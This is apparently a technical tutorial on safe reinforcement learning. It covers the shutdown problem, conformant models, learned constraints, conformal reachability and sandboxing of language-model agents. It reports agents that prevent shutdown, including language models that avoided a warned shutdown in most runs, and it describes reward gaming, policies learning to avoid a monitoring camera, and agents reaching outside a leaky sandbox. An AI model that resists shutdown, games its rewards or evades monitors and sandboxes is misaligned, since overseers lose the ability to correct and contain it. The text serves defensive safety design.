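*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines why shutdown is difficult for agents in general, including ones that do not maximise a reward. It considers an agent with three options. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case somebody presses it with probability $g$. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to $f$, or try to cause one, which raises it to $h$.

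The First Theorem states that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably choose to prevent the press. If its preference is the other way round, it will reliably cause one. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which others are available;
- it predicts its own next choice when it evaluates an action;
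- it does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
- it does not mind a shift of probability between prospects it considers equally good;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

The Second Theorem suggests that most useful agents will have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent looks for facts and prefers more facts to fewer, in both short and long runs. If each run can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every two prospects and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent between the short run and the long run in at most six of those 36 pairs. A designer therefore can't make the agent indifferent to shutdown in general by adjusting how much it values a short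 run, just as no single value of $c$ works for every delivery.

The Third Theorem concerns patience. In Thornley's example, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to get 101 facts at the next step will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to prevent shutdown. Holtman also describes an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Planning this way limits such sacrifices but also rules out useful long-term plans.

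An agent with an edited planning model can be patient and discriminating and still leave the button alone. Thornley stresses that the probabilities in the theorems are the agent's own, not those of the world. If a press has no effect in the agent's model, the agent expects the same future with or without one, so it has no preference between them. If the model rules out a press altogether, then $f$, $g$ and $h$ are all zero, and preventing a press achieves nothing. The edit therefore avoids the theorems' conclusions without changing the agent's preferences, and an agent that corrected its model would have the usual reasons to interfere with the button. Thornley gives the existing example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which is easy to shut down because it does not know that it can be shut down.

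Corrective rewards avoid the theorems differently. The agent may have an accurate model, but Thornley notes that the correction violates the first assumption in the list by repeatedly adjusting the agent's preferences so that a press never matters. He thinks the approach has some promise but, citing Soares and colleagues, adds that such agents are still not fully shutdownable.

Whether these methods are worth the loss in performance depends partly on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that existing theorems and experiments do not yet show that it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe, and that some proposed solutions make agents much less useful. In one experiment he reviews, researchers warned thirteen language models that their next step in a series of maths problems would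 trigger a shutdown. Three of them avoided it in 88% to 95% of runs. In a follow-up on three leading models, the resistance disappeared when researchers told them how to comply. In the delivery example, ignoring the button loses an average of 0.5 per delivery. The indifferent robot averages 8, while a robot that could not disable the button but planned with the true model would save its work and average 8.5.

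## Checking that the constraint holds in the world

Deleting the short route from $A(\text{Start})$ changes only the model, so the robot may still be able to take that route in the building. A constraint in the transition dynamics is therefore a claim that a certain event can't happen in the world. A physical barrier, such as a locked gate, can make the claim true, and so can a software barrier, such as a motor controller that rejects the command. Without either, the designer has only assumed that the claim is true, as in the altered planning models that left out the wet floor.

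Some assumptions in the model are harmless. For example, assuming that the robot can't drive through a brick wall requires no extra barrier, because the wall already stops it. The remaining task is to find out which of the other assumptions are false.

### Conformant models

A model is conformant if its predicted outcomes include every outcome that the real system can produce. For an MDP, this means that for every state $s$ and permitted action $a$,

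$$P_{\text{world}}(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(s' \mid s,a) > 0$$

The ban can hold in the building even if the model's probabilities are wrong, because the deletion algorithm depends only on which outcomes are possible. It holds if the model is conformant and the deleted actions really are unavailable. Outcomes that exist only in the model don't break the ban, although they may cause the algorithm to delete safe actions.

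A conformant model is not enough to guarantee a limit on average cost. The model is still conformant if the chance of a crossing is 0.1 in the model and 0.2 in the world. But a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its route would then cross 0.1 times per delivery, twice the limit of 0.05.

Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model for provably safe reinforcement learning. The model can be much simpler than the full MDP, but it has to cover everything relevant to safety. Where no such model exists, their methods don't apply.

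A small omission can matter a great deal over time. Suppose the model gives the long route no chance of a crossing, but on one delivery in 5,000 a cleaner has just mopped it. The chance of at least one crossing in $n$ deliveries is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\Big)^n$$

At 40 deliveries a day for 250 days, $n$ is 10,000 and the chance of at least one crossing is about 86%. A test of 1,000 deliveries would probably miss the problem, since it has an 82% chance of showing no crossing. The designer would need about 15,000 deliveries without a crossing to rule out a rate this high with 95% confidence.

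*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conformance, which allow different conclusions about the real system.

| Kind | What the model must be able to reproduce | What carries over to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset | Every output, one time step at a time | Bans on outputs |
| Trace | Every whole sequence of outputs | Rules about the order of outputs |
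| Simulation | Every sequence of states and outputs together | Properties of the states as well |

Suppose a model treats the floor as either wet all day or dry all day, while the real floor can change between deliveries. The model has reachset conformance because it allows either a wet or a dry floor for any single delivery. But in the model, a floor that is dry in the morning stays dry, so a robot that relied on this would sometimes cross a wet floor in the afternoon. The condition on $P_{\text{world}}$ excludes this mistake because it compares outcomes state by state.

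*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) warns that a ban carries over from the model to the real system only if the designer checks the model with a calculation at least as conservative as the one that established its conformance.

No finite set of measurements can establish exact conformance, so Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff settle for a probability. They start with an ordinary model, add bounded uncertainty to it, and find the smallest uncertainty that accounts for every measured run. If the method fits $d$ numbers to $n$ independent runs, then on average the model covers a new run with probability at least $1 - d/(n+1)$. They also bound the risk of an unlucky sample:

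$$\Pr[\text{coverage} \ge 1-\epsilon] \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{n-i}$$

For the pendulum, $d = 5$ under the first two kinds of conformance. With 500 measured runs, the model covers at least 95% of new runs, with confidence above $1 - 10^{-6}$. Raising coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

In effect, this replaces a hard constraint with a limit on the probability of failure. Even if the designer proves that no run of the model violates the constraint, up to 5% of real runs may fall outside the model, where the proof doesn't apply. The measured runs must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate, so tests in a dry summer can't establish the figure for winter.

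Replacing a part or updating the software causes a similar problem, because no statistical guarantee remains until there are new measurements. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) suggest widening the uncertainty in the meantime by a margin based on engineering judgment, then checking safety again. They modelled a car brake on a test bench, and a model fitted to six operating conditions also covered the measured runs in two others, although they say that useful guarantees would take many more tests.

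### Checking the constraint step by step

The designer can begin with a list of every forbidden outcome and what prevents it. For the parcel robot, the list might look like this:

| Edit to the dynamics | What could make it true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The short route is unavailable | A motor controller rejects the command | Somebody installs a controller without the rule |
| The run ends on the wet floor | A sensor cuts power to the wheels | The robot slides on after the power goes off |
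| A shift contains at most one crossing | A counter closes the route after one crossing | The counter returns to zero when the robot restarts |
| The wet floor is missing from the planning model | Nothing | The robot crosses as often as before |

An entry of "nothing" is a bad result. "The robot has learned not to" is also a bad result, because it describes the policy rather than the dynamics.

Next comes a search for other ways to reach the same outcome. Let $u(s)$ be the highest probability, under any policy that uses permitted actions, of ever entering the wet floor from state $s$. It is 1 on the wet floor and 0 in "Delivered", and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

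$$u(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s')$$

Under a ban, $u(\text{Start})$ should be exactly zero. If the designer has deleted only the short route and the route through the kitchen crosses the wet floor 2% of the time, $u(\text{Start})$ is 0.02, and the policy that achieves it shows which route is still open. In a simulator too large for this calculation, the designer can train a second agent whose only reward is for causing the forbidden outcome. That agent's failure proves little, because it may just have learned badly. Neither method can find a route that the simulator lacks, so somebody should also search the building itself for one, using a painted square to stand in for the wet floor.

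Violations also need to be measured separately from reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, is an early model for this, and Langlois and Everitt later adapted its off-switch and whisky problems. Each of its small environments has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance measure, which the agent never sees and which scores the behaviour the designer wants. In one environment, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and standing on a bucket makes them all look watered. The performance measure counts only plants that have been watered, so an agent on the bucket gets a high reward and a low performance score.

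For the parcel robot, a camera above the wet floor could play this role. It should be separate from the sensor that stops the robot, since a fault in a shared sensor could both let the robot cross and hide the crossing. The camera's data should also be kept out of training, or the robot may learn to avoid the camera. It would be a bad sign if reward and the number of violations rose together.

The unit used to measure violations also matters. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports reward alongside the average number of violations per time step, in environments where a violation ends the run. A robot that always violates the constraint on its second step then has a rate of 0.5 per step, and one that always does so on its hundredth has a rate of 0.01, even though both violate it in every run. It is safer to report the share of runs with a violation as well. The designer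 should also decide beforehand which violations count. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety proofs for cars and robots often exclude unavoidable accidents that others cause. This exclusion is reasonable for assigning blame, but it lowers the count.

Another useful test is to run the trained policy in simulation with the edit removed. Suppose a filter sends the robot the long way, but the robot has learned to propose the short route every time. Without the filter, it crosses the wet floor on one delivery in ten. If the real filter fails on one delivery in 1,000, the robot will cross about once in 10,000 deliveries. A robot that had learned to propose the long route would not cross even when the filter failed. A violation rate close to that of an agent trained without any constraint is a bad result, because it means all the safety comes from the edit. For a policy trained with early termination,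 removing the edit means letting the run continue after the robot enters the wet floor, which shows whether it can get off.

If the state includes a budget, the designer can vary it and compare the results with what an optimal policy would do. Over shifts of three deliveries, the parcel robot should produce these figures:

| Budget per shift | Average reward | Average crossings | Most crossings possible |
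|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 28.84 | 0.271 | 1 |
| 2 | 29.96 | 0.299 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.3 | 3 |

If the reward is the same at every budget, the policy probably doesn't depend on the budget. The average number of crossings hardly differs between budgets of 1 and 3, so the designer should look at the worst shifts instead. A quicker test is to start the robot with its budget already spent. Any choice of the short route is then a failure, and the designer doesn't have to wait for a rare shift with two crossings.

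The designer should also log both the proposed and the executed actions. If violations stay at zero while the filter changes more and more of the proposals, the policy is proposing more forbidden actions, and the violation count doesn't reveal it. If the filter never intervenes, either the policy has learned the constraint or the filter isn't connected. The designer can check by sending a forbidden action in the simulator. If the robot executes it, the filter isn't working.

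### When the dynamics change

A robot that passes these checks may later move to another building, where different actions are dangerous. If the designer inferred the constraint from an expert's behaviour, it may no longer be correct there. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of storing what the learner infers. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning produces a separate cost function that marks states and actions as forbidden, while inverse reward correction produces a term that, when added to the reward, makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

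In their example, an unsafe path is worth 2 and a safe path is worth 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 on the unsafe path lowers its value to 0.5, which explains the choice. In a new environment, the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe path 0.5. With the same correction, the unsafe path is worth 1 and the agent takes it, so the correction fails in the same way as a hand-written penalty. A cost function that forbids the unsafe state would still rule the path out.

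Yue and colleagues prove that, for hard constraints, a learned cost function still prevents violations wherever the forbidden regions of the old and new environments overlap. They also derive conditions on the rewards and dynamics under which a reward correction leads to unsafe behaviour. For limits that allow some cost, the guarantee no longer holds, because a run can visit a costly state and stay within the limit if it incurs little enough cost elsewhere. The cost function still has an advantage, since changes in the reward don't affect it.

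In the experiments, agents crossed four small grids while avoiding forbidden squares. The new environments raised the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents with transferred reward corrections entered forbidden squares, while agents with transferred cost functions learned to avoid them and earned about as much reward as the expert. The theory predicts that a fixed correction will perform poorly under these conditions, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it would arise in practice.

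Learning a separate cost function takes more data. Ignoring other constants, the upper bounds on the number of samples differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the original environments, the reward corrections converged faster.

A learned ban can still be wrong in a new environment. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under idealised conditions the learner recovers the nonviable states, from which the expert could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation, rather than the expert's original ban. An expert never enters banned or nonviable states, so the learner can't use demonstrations to tell them apart.

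In the building with the loading bay, the demonstrator would avoid both the wet floor and the bay, and the learner would forbid both. If somebody then built a dry exit from the bay, the robot would still avoid the bay for no reason. Which states are viable also depends on the robot. Qadri and colleagues trained a learner on about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated vehicles, one agile and one sluggish, that had to avoid a round obstacle. The sluggish vehicle needed more room to turn, so its learned forbidden region was larger. The agile vehicle would be too cautious if that region were transferred to it. In other cases, a transferred constraint may be impossible for any policy to satisfy.

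These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, whose guarantee covers only the overlap and so does not extend to new dangers. A wet floor in a different corridor would be missing from both the cost function and the correction. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids, which should come closer to the original ban.

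Varied demonstrations also help with rewards. Earlier work found that a learned reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a method that chooses which dynamics to ask the expert about next, and the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations. But varied demonstrations don't protect a penalty when the designer adds a new and larger task reward.

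### Constraints learned from text

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) tested a learned constraint in a grid of 25 rooms described in text, with states such as "You are in room (1, 2)". An agent moved through the grid and had to avoid a danger zone. It learned from good and bad demonstrations which moves were dangerous, then received a penalty proportional to the predicted danger. After 100 rounds of training, the agent faced a second danger zone as well.

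| Agent, after the change | Safe arrivals | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Learned constraint | 23% | 1.52 |
| Hand-written constraint | 21% | 1.86 |
| No constraint | 19% | 2.59 |
| Language model with learned constraint | 20% | 0 |
| Language model with hand-written constraint | 90% | 0.04 |

The learned constraint reduced violations, but it beat the hand-written one by no more than the variation between the ten trials. The agents kept training on new demonstrations that included the second danger zone, so the result is evidence of adaptation, not transfer. In the first three rows, the learned constraint was a table of numbers, one for each room and move, rather than a rule in natural language.

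DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a danger zone but reached the goal safely in only a fifth of episodes. A robot can also avoid every violation by never leaving its charging station, so a violation count should be reported with a measure of task performance.

### Conformal reachability for unknown dynamics

A designer who has no trustworthy model can learn one and measure how wrong it is. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, do this for policies that control simulated vehicles, drones and other machines. The check has four steps:

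1. Train a neural network to predict the next state, and use it repeatedly to predict a whole run.
2. Run the policy in the real environment from random starting states, and record how far each run departs from its prediction.
3. Choose a margin for each time step so that a new run stays within all the margins with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any model, however inaccurate.
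4. Predict runs from $N$ new starting states. A start passes if no state within the margins is unsafe at any step.

If $|V|$ of the $N$ starts pass, the probability that a run stays safe for the whole period is at least

$$\Big(\frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

The square root allows for luck in the choice of starting states, and $\delta$ is the chance that this allowance is too small. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 runs to set the margins and 2,000 new starts, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if every start passes, the guarantee is $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83$. A smaller $\alpha$ raises this maximum, but it also widens the margins, so fewer starts pass.

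The theorem assumes that the margins are reliable for every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. Subtracting $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$ covers this weaker guarantee. The change makes little difference when nearly all starting states pass, and the ceiling is still about 0.83.

Ma and colleagues also trained policies to do well on this check. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, they could guarantee with high probability that their policies would stay safe for at least 50 steps of 0.05 seconds each, or 2.5 seconds in total. None of the five existing methods they compared had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Their policies also rarely broke the constraints in much longer tests, but they had no guarantee over those periods.

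On the drone tasks, two of the older methods also had guarantees for long periods, because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place. The new policies earned much more reward on these tasks, but in some other environments they earned less than competing policies that were less safe.

The result is a limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period, for one policy and one distribution of starting states. A retrained policy will visit different states, so the designer needs new data to set the margins. The method also requires the agent to observe the full state, a requirement that Ma and colleagues call the most important open problem.

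### Sandboxes and permission lists

A language-model agent acts by running commands and using tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Designers often restrict it with a permission list, which specifies the tools it may use, or with a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. In MDP terms, a permission list sets the available actions $A(s)$, while a designer who relies on a sandbox is claiming that no available action can change anything outside it. The network settings have to block internet access, because writing "you have no internet access" in the agent's instructions doesn't block it. If those settings have a gap, the agent may be able to reach the internet even though the designer believes it is isolated.

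The checks for the parcel robot also apply, with small changes, to a software agent. An agent without a tool for deleting files can still delete one if it can run code and the operating system lets that code delete files. The designer has banned an action by name but left its outcome reachable, as with the short route and the kitchen. Making the files read-only blocks the outcome itself. Before giving the agent access to anything valuable, the designer can fill the sandbox with dummy files and accounts and reward a test agent for changing something outside the sandbox.

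The log of refused commands serves as the comparison of proposed and executed actions. An agent that keeps requesting forbidden tools is relying on the barrier, even if nothing bad has happened yet. The designer should keep the record of what actually changed on a machine the agent can't reach, so that the agent can't alter it. Any new tool, software library or network permission changes the transition dynamics, so the designer has to repeat the tests after each one.
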